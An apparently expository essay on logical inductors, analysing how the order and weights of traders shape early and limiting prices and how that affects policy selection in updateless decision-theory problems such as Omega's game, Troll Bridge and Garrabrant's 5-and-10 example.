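Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for logical inductors, which they call the Occam bounds. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest input that makes a fixed universal computer output the sentence φ. For any logical inductor there is a positive constant C such that the limiting price of φ is

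- at least C × 2^(-κ(φ)), unless the axioms refute φ
- at most 1 − C × 2^(-κ(φ)), unless the axioms prove φ.

For example, if the axioms don't refute a sentence with a 20-bit description, its limiting price is at least C divided by about a million, even if every trader near the top of the list bets against it.

The proof uses a series of traders, one for each whole number K. Trader K buys up to K + 1 shares of any sentence φ whose price is below 2^(-κ(φ))/(K + 1). It therefore spends at most 2^(-κ(φ)) dollars on each sentence. These amounts add up to no more than $1 over all sentences, so the trader never risks more than $1. (No program can compute κ exactly, but the trader can use estimates of 2^(-κ(φ)) that rise towards the true value.)

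Suppose that no constant C worked. Then for every K there would be a sentence that the axioms don't refute, with a price so low that trader K would buy all K + 1 shares. In a world where the sentence is true, the trader would gain at least K dollars. We could then combine suitable fractions of these traders into a single efficient trader that risked at most $1 and had no limit on its possible gains. No such trader can exist if the market is a logical inductor.

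The theorem holds whichever universal computer we use to measure κ, because changing the computer only changes C. But C also depends on the inductor, and therefore on the order of the traders. For example, if the combined trader is in tenth place, its copy with a budget of $1 can gain at most 3 × 2^11 = 6,144 dollars. With that limit, the fractions in the published proof, which halve from one trader in the series to the next, guarantee only that C is at least about 2^(-6160). Fractions of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on raise this guarantee to about 2^(-39). If this improved trader is in 20th place instead of tenth, the guarantee drops to about 2^(-69).

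The true value of C may be much larger than these minimums. Still, the bounds apply only to limiting prices, and with C at these minimums, the bounds allow almost any limiting price for a sentence the axioms leave undecided.

### Reordering without a constant factor

Some changes to the list of traders are like changing the universal computer, in that they alter every weight by at most a constant factor. For example, if we swap the first trader with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on down the list, no weight changes by more than a factor of two.

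But suppose we swap the traders in places 10 and 20, 100 and 200, 1,000 and 2,000, and so on. A program can make all these swaps, so the new list also gives a logical inductor. The swaps divide the weight of the 10th trader by about a thousand, the 100th by about 10^30, and the 1,000th by about 10^301 (unless the list has a duplicate of it between its old and new places). These factors grow without limit, so no constant is large enough to cover every trader.

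A change of programming language can have the same effect. Suppose we list the traders' programs from shortest to longest, and every program is one bit longer in the new language. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, so a trader in kth place moves to roughly place 2k. Its weight falls from 2^(-k) to 2^(-2k), a factor of 2^k, which grows without limit as k increases. In Solomonoff induction, the extra bit would only halve the program's weight.

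If we made the same swaps in a list of Solomonoff's hypotheses, the weights in the list would change by the same factors. The old and new priors would still agree up to a constant factor because, as Wood and colleagues note, a universal mixture is itself one of the hypotheses. The old prior therefore appears on the new list with a positive weight. That entry ensures that every hypothesis keeps at least a fixed fraction of its old weight, wherever the swaps have put it.

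No entry on a list of efficient traders could do this job. TradingFirm eventually has to run every efficient trader, and no single polynomial limits the time they all take, so it is not an efficient trader itself and one list's TradingFirm does not appear on another list. Garrabrant and colleagues do prove that when a logical inductor predicts a sequence of bits that the axioms do not constrain, it gives each string at least a fixed fraction of its Solomonoff probability in the limit. All inductors therefore have a similar minimum, but their limiting prices can differ above it.

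A programmer could restore the constant factor by giving each trader a weight of 2^(-ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its program in bits. If no program is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most 1, so they meet the conditions of the proof. Translating the traders into another language would then change each weight by at most a constant factor set by the length of the translator. LIA's standard weights instead depend on a trader's place in the order and fall far more steeply.

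### The price of a late place

Large differences in weight would matter less if good traders made up for them quickly. A trader in kth place that bets as if it had $1 has only 2^(-k) dollars after scaling. Its money has to double k times before it reaches $1 and the trader can compete with those at the top. If its money grows at a rate of g per day, each doubling takes (ln 2)/g days, so the trader needs

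k × (ln 2)/g days.

At 1% a day, the money doubles about every 69 days. A trader in 20th place needs about 1,400 days, and a trader in 1,000th place needs about 69,000, in addition to the 1,000 days it has to wait before it can trade. With weights of 1/(k(k+1)), which shrink more slowly, the 1,000th trader would start with about a millionth of a dollar and would need only about 1,400 days.

These figures assume that the trader reinvests its profits. Budgeter can shrink an order but never enlarges one, so the trader's own program has to track its winnings and place larger orders as they grow. If the 1,000th trader kept its orders the same size and gained one cent a day before scaling, it would need about 10^303 days to gain $1 after scaling.

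The growth rate also depends on how soon the trader can use its winnings. Budgeter checks every plausible world, including those in which the trader's latest bets have failed, so a trader waiting for a theorem to settle its bets can't count on that money yet, unless it can sell its shares at a profit first. Suppose a trader stakes everything on sentences priced at 50 cents, is always right, and waits 1,000 days each time for the deductive process to publish the answer. Its money doubles every 1,000 days, so the 1,000 doublings it needs from 1,000th place take a million days.

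We can also express the effect of a late place in terms of the market's errors. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) studies a market in which every trader bets to maximize the long-run growth rate of its money. The market price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their money. If the best trader starts with a fraction 2^(-k) of the money, the market's total log score is at most k bits worse than that trader's. For a trader in 1,000th place, that is 1,000 bits, as in the Solomonoff example. LIA's traders don't have to bet this way, but the calculation shows what g measures, since a trader's money grows quickly when the market's predictions are much worse than its own and slowly when they are nearly as good.

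Some traders don't have to wait for their money to grow, because Budgeter only limits losses. It lets through an order of any size if the order can't lose money in any plausible world. One such trader is the one that buys φ and not-φ when their prices add up to less than $1. Call the shortfall the gap, and suppose the trader buys 2^n × gap shares of each on day n. If it is in kth place, its scaled gain that day is 2^(n-k) × gap² dollars in every plausible world. But its scaled gains can never total more than $3, because MarketMaker allows at most $1 and the other traders can lose at most $2. Twenty days after the trader enters, the gap must therefore be below 0.2 cents, whether the trader is in 10th place or 1,000th.

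The same method works for a trader that buys published theorems for less than $1. For both traders, a late place in the order delays the correction mainly because the trader starts trading later.

A trader with a good method of predicting the digits of π can't use this shortcut. Until the deductive process settles a digit, every bet on it loses money in some plausible world, so Budgeter limits the size of the bet. Such a trader in 1,000th place has to double its money 1,000 times before its predictions affect the price much.

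## The case that a frozen policy inherits the order

An agent with a fixed cut-off chooses its policy before a logical inductor's long-run guarantees take effect. The quality of the policy therefore depends on whether anything keeps the prices reasonable on the cut-off day, m.

### Any prices can appear on day m

The logical induction criterion does not ensure that the prices on any given day m are reasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that we can take any logical inductor, replace its prices on day m with any belief state, and still have a logical inductor.

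Suppose two copies of an agent will play Omega's game with a digit of π and the $10,000 prize. We set the day-m price of "the digit is even" to 0.5 in one copy's market and to 1 in the other's. The two markets have the same prices on every other day, so their limiting prices are also the same. The first copy will pay Omega every time, and the second will refuse every time.

We could do the same for any policy that some belief state favours, including ones that nobody would defend. For example, giving away $100 for nothing is worse than keeping it, whatever the digits of π are, but an agent will still choose to give it away if the day-m prices put a high probability on "agents that give away $100 end up richer".

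The altered market is still a logical inductor, so its later prices can reflect how badly such agents do. But the agent no longer evaluates policies by then, so those prices can help only if the frozen policy uses them.

In practice, LIA calculates each day's prices from its traders' trades, and nobody overwrites them. We therefore also need to know how far the prices can move when only the list of traders and their weights change.

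### What a list can make LIA believe

The order and weights of the traders can move the inductor's beliefs as far as we like. Given any belief state with a target price q for each of s sentences, we can define a trader that does nothing until day 20 and then buys (q − p)/s shares of each sentence, where p is the sentence's price. This trader can lose at most 25 cents in total, so Budgeter never shrinks its trades.

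We put this trader first in the list and fill places 2 to 20 with programs that never trade. Every other trader follows from place 21 onwards, so the result is still a logical inductor. On day 20 no other trader can trade, because the one in place 21 can't start until day 21.

MarketMaker checks every assignment of truth values, including the one in which all of the trader's bets win. If p is below q, the trader buys, and it gains (q − p)(1 − p)/s when the sentence is true. This is at least (q − p)²/s, and the same minimum holds when p is above q and the trader sells. With the top trader's weight of 1/2, its scaled gain is therefore at least

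1/2 × (the average of (q − p)² over the s sentences).

MarketMaker accepts only prices at which the gain is at most 2^(-20), so the average squared error is at most 2^(-19), or about two millionths. If the belief state has 100 sentences, no price can be more than 1.4 cents from its target. The targets could even be incoherent, such as 0.9 for both φ and not-φ, because no trader that would profit from this mistake can trade before day 21.

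A list that starts with 19 idle programs is an extreme case, but the top trader can also overrule active competitors if the programmer gives it enough weight. Let its weight be V instead of 1/2, and let L be the most that the other traders can lose in total. MarketMaker keeps TradingFirm's total gain below $1, so the top trader's scaled gain is below 1 + L dollars in every plausible world.

Suppose the targets are coherent. We can then give each plausible world a probability so that every target q is the total probability of the worlds in which its sentence is true. On average over these worlds, a share is worth q, and the trader's order gains (q − p)²/s on each sentence. The average gain can't be larger than the largest gain, so

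V × (the average of (q − p)²) < 1 + L.

Under the standard weights, the traders from second place down can lose at most $1 between them. If we keep those weights and set V to 2,000,000, the average squared error is below one millionth, and with 100 sentences every price is within a cent of its target. The weights still have a finite total, so this market is also a logical inductor.

This calculation requires coherent targets because Budgeter doesn't limit riskless trades. Suppose the targets are 0.3 for both φ and not-φ. Buying the pair for 60 cents is riskless, so Budgeter allows an order of any size. The top trader then has to outweigh the size of that order as well as the money behind it.

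For example, suppose the second trader buys 2^20 × gap shares of each sentence on day 20, where the gap is $1 minus the sum of the two prices. With V at 2,000,000, both prices are then about 0.37. If the second trader instead buys 2^40 × gap shares, both prices are almost exactly 0.5. But the second trader's order is finite on any given day, so a large enough V would still pull the prices to 0.3.

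Nobody would choose such a weight by accident, but the calculation shows that LIA's construction doesn't ensure reasonable early prices. Early prices are reasonable only if the programmer chooses a reasonable list of traders and reasonable weights.

### Why the limiting prices can't be frozen either

Freezing the limiting prices instead might avoid bad early prices. No program can calculate the limiting prices exactly, but we can ask whether an agent that had them could use them every day from then on.

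*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* proves that a market with the same prices every day fails the logical induction criterion, even if those are the limiting prices of a logical inductor. If the prices are incoherent, a trader can make the same riskless profit every day. The proof for coherent prices uses sentences about an infinite string of bits whose values the axioms don't determine. There are 2^n possibilities for the first n bits, and exactly one is true. Their prices add up to 1, so at least one has a price of at most 1/2^n.

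Each day, the trader in the proof sells whatever it holds and spends $1 on the next sentence of this kind. Because prices never change, it always gets its dollar back and is never down more than $1. When it reaches a sentence that costs $1/1,024 per share, it holds 1,024 shares and is up $1,023 in any world where the sentence is true. The possible gain grows without limit as the strings get longer, so the trader exploits the market. In an ordinary logical inductor, the price could fall before the trader sold its shares, so it could lose its dollar again and again.

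The essay treats this as a possible fault in the criterion, which appears to govern how prices move on their way to the limit rather than the limit. It suggests two weaker definitions of exploitation. One would count only gains in a set of worlds with positive probability. The other would require a trader's value to grow towards infinity, since the trader in the proof is down $1 most of the time and only occasionally up by a large amount.

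A reader argued that a trader could still exploit constant prices after the second change. The trader could look for a series of ever longer statements, "φ_1", "φ_1 and φ_2" and so on, where a share of the nth costs at most 2^(-n) dollars. It spends 2^(-n) dollars on the nth statement and keeps the shares. It spends at most $1 in total and gets at least one share each time, so its gains grow without limit if all the statements are true.

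The criterion therefore allows any belief state on a single day, but a market that keeps the same belief state forever can't satisfy it. Because the criterion applies to how prices change, we can't use it to judge whether the prices on day m are good enough for choosing a policy. The result also applies directly to some frozen policies, such as accepting every bet at the day-m prices. An agent with that policy acts like a market with constant prices, so the same kind of trader could exploit it.

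### Omega's game with a small prize

A much milder change to the list can also reverse a policy. With traders A and B, whose target prices for φ are 0.8 and 0.2, the exact day-2 price of φ is 0.6 if A is at the top and 0.4 if B is. Suppose Omega uses φ as its coin, asking for $100 if φ is true and, if φ is false, paying $120 to any agent that would have handed over the $100. At a price of q, paying is now worth −100q + 120(1 − q) dollars, so it is better than refusing if q is below 120/220, or about 0.545. A policy chosen at the day-2 price is therefore to refuse if A is at the top and to pay if B is.

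| Trader at the top | Price of φ | Value of paying, $120 prize | Policy | Value of paying, $10,000 prize | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −$12 | Refuse | $3,940 | Pay |
| B | 0.4 | $32 | Pay | $5,960 | Pay |

With the $120 prize, the two agents freeze opposite policies, although their markets have the same traders and the same published theorems. Over 1,000 games in which Omega uses φ as the coin, the agent with B at the top loses $100,000 if φ is true and gains $120,000 if φ is false. The other agent neither gains nor loses money. Neither agent would change what it does even if the deductive process published φ the next day.

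The result also depends on the cut-off day and on the order in which MarketMaker searches for prices. If it tries fractions with small denominators first, it posts a price of 0.5 on days 2 to 4, whichever trader is at the top. At that price, paying has an expected value of $10, so both agents pay. They adopt different policies only if the cut-off is day 5, when the posted prices first reach 0.6 and 0.4.

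A larger prize makes the choice less sensitive to the list. With prices of 0.6 and 0.4, the agents disagree only if the prize is between about $67 and $150. With a $10,000 prize, paying is better at any price below 0.99. No arrangement of A and B can produce an exact price that high, because the price is always a weighted average of their targets. The agent would refuse only if the list included another trader with a target close to 1 and most of the weight.

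When a small change in price is enough to reverse the policy, a wrong choice also tends to cost less. Suppose a well-informed market would have priced φ at 0.5. By refusing, the agent with A at the top gives up an expected $10 per game if the prize is $120, compared with $4,950 if it is $10,000. But $10 is a tenth of what Omega asks for, so if Omega asked for $1 million and offered $1.2 million, the same mistake would cost an expected $100,000. The agent would also repeat the mistake in every game.

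### A cut-off that moves

An agent with a growing cut-off will eventually choose its policies from later prices, but this may take a very long time. Under Demski's logarithmic f, the agent chooses its policy for day 1,000,000 from the prices of day 20, when at most 20 traders have traded. The 1,000th trader on the list has no effect on the agent's policy until about day 10^301.

The theorem about ruined days is still a problem for such an agent. Replacing the market's prices on the first 20 days changes only 20 belief states, but the agent uses those states to choose its policies until about day 1,500,000. Replacing the prices on the first 40 days would affect its policies for about 1.5 trillion days.

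With so few traders, the market may have no useful prices for many policies. Garrabrant and colleagues define the probability of φ given ψ as the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, or as 1 if ψ has a price of 0. Suppose the agent uses this rule, and none of the first 20 traders has traded any sentence about a certain policy. The sentence saying that the agent follows the policy then has a price of 0. Given that sentence, every statement about how well things go has a probability of 1, so the policy has the highest possible expected value. The agent would prefer it to any policy that the market had evaluated.

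A different rule for prices of 0 would avoid this, but the agent would still choose the policy with the highest estimate. If the market's estimates for 1,000 equally good policies contain random errors, that policy will be one the market has overvalued. Demski would therefore let the set of policies grow only slowly, so that a trader can find all the policies near the top and profit by betting that they are overvalued, which lowers their prices. This works only once such a trader has entered the market with enough money, and whether that has happened by day 20 depends on the list of traders.

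### When a policy hides its own mistakes

In some problems, the agent's policy also determines what evidence the market gets. Demski's example is Troll Bridge, in which an agent gets 5 points for staying on its side of a bridge and 10 for crossing safely. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, only if the agent crosses because it is trying a policy at random.

Suppose the market starts with traders that expect crossing to end badly. The agent then crosses only when it explores at random, and each time it does, the troll blows up the bridge. The evidence always supports the traders' belief, even though crossing by choice would have been safe. A market that starts with more optimistic traders will at first lead its agent to cross and collect 10 points.

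Demski doubts that even the optimistic agent will keep crossing as its cut-off grows. If the market had a proof that crossing leads to 0 points, the agent would never choose to cross. It could then cross only by exploring, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if crossing is provably bad, it is bad. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this implication can also prove that crossing is bad. Once the cut-off is late enough for the market to have this proof, the agent stops crossing. Demski says this happens for any f that keeps growing, but had not checked the proof in detail.

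Paul Christiano was not convinced, and suggested considering a market where a trader with 90% of the starting money favors crossing. Demski replied that if the price of a statement jumps to 1 as soon as somebody proves it, this trader would be "knocked out immediately", but agreed that a slower market might behave differently. LIA's prices don't jump like this, as their slow response to the publication of φ showed, so a heavily weighted trader could keep the agent crossing for some time after the proof appeared.

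If the argument is right, the list of traders matters more under a fixed cut-off than under a growing one. With the optimistic traders, an agent that chooses before the proof is available will get 10 points each time it deliberately crosses, while with the pessimistic ones it will get 5 each time it stays put.

### How fast the cut-off should grow

An agent that wants to avoid the errors in very early prices could use a faster-growing f. But the problems that call for an early choice limit how late the cut-off can be. In Omega's game, the agent must choose its policy before the market learns the digit. In Agent Simulates Predictor, if the predictor can run the market only as far as day 10, a policy chosen on day 20 is too late.

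Demski also describes an agent whose creator built it to plant flowers and would not have switched it on if it were going to do anything else. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. It sees a reason to plant them only if it chooses its policy before it knows that it exists.

Demski sees a trade-off here, because to pay Omega even when the digit is easy to compute, "you have to accept crazier possibilities". The policy should come from prices that are late enough to be sensible but early enough not to include the knowledge the agent needs to ignore. There may be no day that meets both conditions. The list can change both limits, because it affects when sensible traders enter and how soon the market accepts a published digit. We therefore can't choose f well without knowing which list the market uses.

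Demski ends by asking whether there is "a principled way to avoid the chaos of a too-early market state" without learning too much. Richard Ngo suggested adding another level. The agent would use the prices of day f(f(n)) to decide how to use those of day f(n), and then use those of day f(n) to decide how to use those of day n. If f is a logarithm, an agent acting on day 1,000,000 would use the prices of day 4 to decide how to use those of day 20. At most four traders would have traded by day 4, so the traders at the top of the list would matter even more.

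Martín Soto replied that extra levels give more protection against learning too much, but also lead to more silly decisions by the earliest level. Soto argues that no general solution exists, because a market is chaotic early on only for lack of information, and the knowledge we want to avoid is information too. To separate the information it needs from the knowledge it should avoid, an agent must already know which information to use. It could find this out by thinking for a long time, but then it would have learned everything it was trying to avoid. Otherwise it has to be lucky enough to start with the right beliefs. Soto concludes that we should look at human beliefs and the problems we expect to face, instead of searching for a rule that works everywhere.

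Demski also favours using human intuitions about which facts to ignore, since ignoring too much or too little can be a serious mistake. An agent may give up control to beings that we don't think exist if it ignores too much, or miss chances to cooperate with others who reason as it does if it ignores too little.

Even if we set Omega aside and ask only for sensible prices, no program can tell us in general how long to wait. Such a program would take any sentence φ and any margin ε and output a day after which the price of φ, if φ is a theorem, always stays above 1 − ε. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no such program exists for any logical inductor over a theory that can describe computations, such as Peano arithmetic.

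They show that the program would let us find out whether any given sentence φ is a theorem. We run two searches at once. One looks for a proof of φ. The other looks for a whole number b and a day n that is later than the program's answer for a margin of 1/b, but on which the price of φ is still at most 1 − 1/b.

If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second cannot. If φ is not a theorem, its limiting price is below 1, so for some large b the price eventually stays below 1 − 1/b and the second search succeeds. So one search always finishes and gives the right answer. But no program can decide for every sentence whether it is a theorem, so the program we started with can't exist.

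No ordering of the traders removes this problem, though some sentences are more predictable than others. For a digit of π, we can calculate a day by which the deductive process will have published the answer. In LIA, we can then use the position in the list of a trader that buys published theorems to work out how long the price could stay wrong. But we can't do this for every sentence that might matter to a policy, so no computable f can guarantee that all the relevant theorems have accurate prices by the cut-off.

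### The race to decide first

Other agents can push the cut-off even earlier. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski returned to the 2017 proposal and asked what happens when two agents both choose their policies early. (UDT is short for updateless decision theory.) In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but they crash if neither does. If one driver commits to never swerving and makes sure the other knows it, a sensible opponent will swerve.

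In a discussion below the essay, a reader described playing Chicken against an agent with far more computing power, which could simulate the reader's decision. The reader would refuse to swerve, expecting the agent to predict this and swerve instead. The agent's extra computing power puts it at a disadvantage here, and it would do better to commit before simulating the reader's decision.

Deciding earlier is never worse in principle, because an agent can always choose a policy of waiting. Two such agents will therefore each try to commit before the other, which Demski calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision". They also have less time to make a harder decision, since a policy has to cover many situations, while an action covers only one.

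For agents that use LIA, each step back in this race leaves fewer traders that can affect the policy. A policy chosen on day 10 depends on at most ten traders. If an agent chose its policy on day 1, only the first trader could affect it. Even that trader might have no influence, because MarketMaker accepts such a wide range of prices on day 1 that its search order may determine which ones it picks.

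Demski compares these agents to people behind a veil of ignorance, an idea from moral philosophy in which people agree on rules without knowing who they will be. An agent can cooperate with its own possible selves this way because they all start from the same beliefs. Separate agents usually have similar beliefs because they have learned about the same world for a long time. If they choose their policies before they have learned much, their beliefs may still differ, and none can check which beliefs the others are using.

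Suppose two agents running LIA with different lists must agree how to divide $100 before anyone has settled φ, or both will get nothing. The first agent has a claim to all the money if φ is true, and the second if φ is false. On day 2, each freezes a policy of accepting no less than its expected share.

If the first agent has trader A at the top of its list, it gives φ a probability of 0.6 and demands $60. If the second has trader B at the top, it gives φ a probability of 0.4, so it also demands $60. The demands add up to $120, and the agents lose the money. If both had used the same list, with either trader at the top, their demands would have added up to $100.

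## Whether the dependence fades with time

Two logical inductors built from different lists of traders eventually agree about every sentence that the axioms prove or refute, but they can disagree forever about sentences that the axioms leave undecided. It is less clear whether their agents can also keep making different choices forever, which depends on how the market limits riskless trades.

### Sentences that the axioms settle

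The price of every theorem approaches 1 and the price of every refutable sentence approaches 0, so any difference that the order of the traders caused in these prices on day 20 shrinks toward 0. But each sentence's price converges at its own rate, and on any given day there are still infinitely many theorems that no trader has traded yet or whose prices still depend on the list of traders.

For some sequences of sentences, the inductors agree before the proofs arrive. If no efficient method can predict whether the nth digit in a sequence of remote digits of π is even, every inductor's day-n price for "the nth digit is even" approaches 0.5. Suppose Omega repeats the game with the $120 prize, using a harder digit each time. In this game, paying is better at any price below about 0.545. Two agents with growing cut-offs may start with opposite policies because their lists differ, but both pay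 once their markets price these digits within 0.04 of 0.5.

Other patterns leave more room for disagreement. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the day-n prices of its three possible outputs on input n must add up to nearly 1 for large n, but that alone doesn't determine the individual prices while the program is still running.

### Sentences that the axioms leave undecided

If the axioms neither prove nor refute φ, its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. The limit can't be 0 because a trader could exploit the market by spending 50 cents on φ when the price falls below 1/2, 25 cents when it falls below 1/4, and so on. The trader would get at least one share each time and never spend more than $1. As the price approached 0, it would collect more and more shares, and φ would stay true in some plausible world. A similar trader rules out a limit of 1. This argument doesn't determine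 which price between 0 and 1 is the limit.

The order of the traders can matter more as time passes. Take traders A and B again, with target prices of 0.8 and 0.2, and suppose that nobody else trades φ and MarketMaker finds exact prices. With A at the top, the price starts closer to A's target, so B risks more each day and loses weight sooner. This moves the price even closer to A's target and reduces A's risk further. The price rises unevenly and is within a cent of 0.8 by day 100. With B at the top, the price falls towards 0.2 in the same way. The gap between the two prices grows from 20 cents on day 2 to a permanent 60 cents.

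A real list contains many other traders, and some of them might trade φ and bring the two prices back together. But we can choose an order that prevents this. Put a trader at the top that does nothing until day 20 and from then on always holds q − p shares of φ, where q is its target and p is the current price. It buys when the price falls and sells when the price rises. Let v be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Adding up the trades shows that the trader's total gain is always at least

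1/2 × ((v − p)² − (v − q)²).

With a target of 0.8, it can therefore never lose more than 32 cents, so Budgeter never interferes. If we give φ probability q, the expected gain is at least (q − p)²/2.

As before, we fill places 2 to 20 with programs that never trade, and put every other trader after them. From day 20 onwards, MarketMaker lets TradingFirm gain at most 2^(-19) dollars in total, and the traders from place 21 down can lose at most another 2^(-19). The top trader has a weight of 1/2, so

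(q − p)²/4 ≤ 2^(-18),

which means that the price stays within 0.4 cents of q on every day from day 20 onwards. The calculation needs φ to be true in some plausible worlds and false in others. If the deductive process publishes φ, the top trader loses its bet and the price goes to 1. If φ is undecidable, that never happens.

Peano arithmetic cannot settle the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent", so it is a sentence of this kind. Every logical inductor over Peano arithmetic learns to expect no contradiction in proofs of up to f(n) symbols, for any computable f, however fast it grows. Yet the price of the general statement can stay near 0.8 forever with one list and near 0.2 with another. If Omega used this sentence as its coin in the $120 game, paying would be worth about −$56 to an agent with the first list and $76 to an agent with the second. The first agent would freeze a policy of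 refusing to pay and the second a policy of paying, however late their cut-offs were.

We could settle this sentence by giving both markets stronger axioms, such as those of set theory, which prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But set theory leaves other sentences undecided, including the statement of its own consistency, and the two lists of traders can lead to different probabilities for those.

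### An agent that always takes the 5

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant describes how a disagreement might last even when nothing about the problem is undecidable. Each day, an agent can take $5, for a utility of 0.5, or $10, for a utility of 1. It uses that day's prices to estimate its expected utility given each choice. It takes the $5 if the estimate for the $5 is higher, and the $10 otherwise.

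We would like every such agent to end up taking the 10. Garrabrant's counterexample is a market in which one trader starts with most of the money. Every day, this trader bets that the agent's utility will be about 0.5 if it takes the 5 and about 0 if it takes the 10. No other trader has enough money to change the estimates much, so the agent takes the 5.

The trader places these bets through conditional contracts, which are void if the condition turns out to be false. We can build one from ordinary shares. Let H be the sentence "the utility is above 0.5". Suppose a share of "the agent takes the 10" costs 20 cents and a share of "the agent takes the 10 and H" costs 10 cents, so the market gives H a probability of 0.5 if the agent takes the 10. The trader sells one share of the second sentence for 10 cents and spends the money on half a share of the first. The results are:

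| What happens | Share sold | Half share bought | Trader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the 5 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Agent takes the 10, H true | −$1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Agent takes the 10, H false | $0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

The contract would lose money if the agent took the 10, because H would then be true. But the trader's bets keep the agent from taking it. The trader loses nothing, because its bets about the 5 are accurate and its bets about the 10 are void, so it can repeat them the next day. The agent therefore takes the 5 forever, and the market never gets evidence of what happens when the agent takes the 10.

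Garrabrant assumes that the deductive process publishes each day's result before the next day's bets. Otherwise the trader's money would still be tied up in earlier bets, and the trader could repeat the trick only on days far enough apart.

### Whether a proof would rescue the agent

In this problem, there is a short proof that taking the 10 gives a utility of 1. A reader, cousin_it, noted that agents with access to a perfect source of proofs can avoid the mistake, and suggested that the fault lies in the logical inductor's approximation. Sam Eisenstat agreed that proofs would help here. If the market's prices followed the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and every proved sentence had a price of 1, the agent would take the 10.

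LIA imposes neither rule on its prices, but *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) argues that LIA's budgets have much the same effect. Once the deductive process publishes "if the agent takes the 10, its utility is 1", the sentences "the agent takes the 10" and "the agent takes the 10 and H" have the same truth value in every plausible world. In the example, a trader could buy the second for 10 cents, sell the first for 20, and keep 10 cents at no risk. Because Budgeter doesn't limit riskless trades, even a trader with very little money could place an enormous order and overwhelm the rich trader.

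The order would have to be large enough to make the difference between the two prices small compared with the price of "the agent takes the 10", which may be close to zero. The post nevertheless concludes that Garrabrant's argument is invalid for the published algorithm. Its author also strongly suspects that the right order of *proofs* could make any given inductor settle on either the 5 or the 10. If so, the agent's choice would still depend on something arbitrary, namely the deductive process instead of the list of traders.

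Eisenstat also pointed out that the example is only an illustration. The approach is meant for problems where the agent lacks the computing power to prove what each action leads to and has to generalize from experience, so no proof arrives in time to correct the rich trader.

Another reader, William_S, asked whether a trader with most of the money is representative of the difficulty. Eisenstat answered that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to consider the worst case. Eisenstat expected the problems found this way to correspond to real ones. This is a reason to take the example seriously, but it doesn't establish how many ordinary lists would produce such an agent.

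William_S also suggested adding rich traders before each decision, to keep the probability of every action above some minimum and make the troublesome trader lose its money. Eisenstat replied that this would not work, because the contracts are void unless the agent takes the 10. Keeping the market's probability of that action above a minimum is not enough to make the trader lose money.

### The cost of exploring

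Garrabrant therefore considers an agent that takes an action, whatever its estimates are, whenever the market gives that action less than a small probability ε. This rule applies to both the 10 and the 5. A market that was too confident about the agent's choice would be wrong every time, so it has to give each action a probability of at least about ε. The agent then takes the less attractive action on a small fraction of days, which the market can't predict.

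Now the rich trader loses money. To keep the agent taking the 5, it has to sell contracts on the 10 for less than 50 cents, and these pay $1 each time the agent explores. If the trader sells one a day and can afford to lose $100, it runs out of money after at most 200 explorations, or about 20,000 days if ε is 1%. The agent then takes the 10 on nearly every day. The list still affects how long the mistake lasts, but not the agent's eventual choice.

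This is little help to an agent with an early cut-off. An agent that explores with 1% probability each day has only about an 18% chance of having explored at least once by day 20.

Exploring can also be dangerous, because an agent that makes many decisions would sooner or later take a disastrous action on purpose. Garrabrant worries more that an action taken while exploring may have different results from the same action taken by choice, because other agents can't predict the exploratory one.

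To show this, Garrabrant changes the problem so that the agent also gets a reward in proportion to the market's price for "the agent takes the 5". Suppose this reward adds up to 100 points to the 5 or 10 for the action itself. With ε at 1%, an agent that nearly always took the 5 would average about 104 points, and one that nearly always took the 10 would average about 11. But the market can't predict when the agent will explore, so exploring never changes the price that day. The agent sees only that taking the 10 gives it 5 more points, and learns to take it. A similar agent learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it. In these problems, every list eventually leads to the same poor result.

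### Testing choices instead of beliefs

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid estimates of what untaken actions would lead to. They agree with Garrabrant that maximizing expected utility with a logical inductor's prices fails, and they don't want to require agents to choose at random. In their theory, a hypothesis recommends an option each day and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The agent chooses an option and gives its own estimate of the reward. It has to meet two conditions:

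- On average, its estimates must not exceed its rewards in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have followed its advice often enough to show that it breaks its promises. The total shortfall in these tests has to grow without limit over the days when the agent rejects it.

We can apply this to the choice between the 5 and the 10. Taking the 10 always gives a reward of 1, so no test can count against the hypothesis "take the 10 and get 1", and the agent can reject it only finitely many times. The agent's estimate must therefore be 1 from some day on. Since its estimates can't be too high on average, its average reward must also approach 1, which requires taking the 10 on almost every day.

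The rich trader in Garrabrant's example succeeds by making the other action look bad. A hypothesis in this theory can only recommend an action and promise a high reward for it, and the agent learns whether the promise was true as soon as it takes that action.

Oesterheld and colleagues' construction still uses a list. Its hypotheses compete in a daily auction, each bidding the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance. In their example, the hypothesis in place i gets 1/(n × i²) on day n, so those near the top of the list get much more. The programmer can break ties in any way.

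These allowances can delay a good hypothesis for a very long time. Suppose the first nine hypotheses recommend the 5 and promise 0.5, and the tenth recommends the 10 and promises 1. The tenth can't win until it has more than 0.5, so it needs

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n)/100 > 0.5,

which takes about 3 × 10^21 days. In first place it could have won on the first or second day. The programmer can shorten the delay by letting the allowances fall more slowly. If they were 1/(√n × i²), which also meets the conditions of the proof, the tenth hypothesis would win after about 660 days. The agent might then overestimate its rewards by more in the meantime, because the total allowance is what limits these errors.

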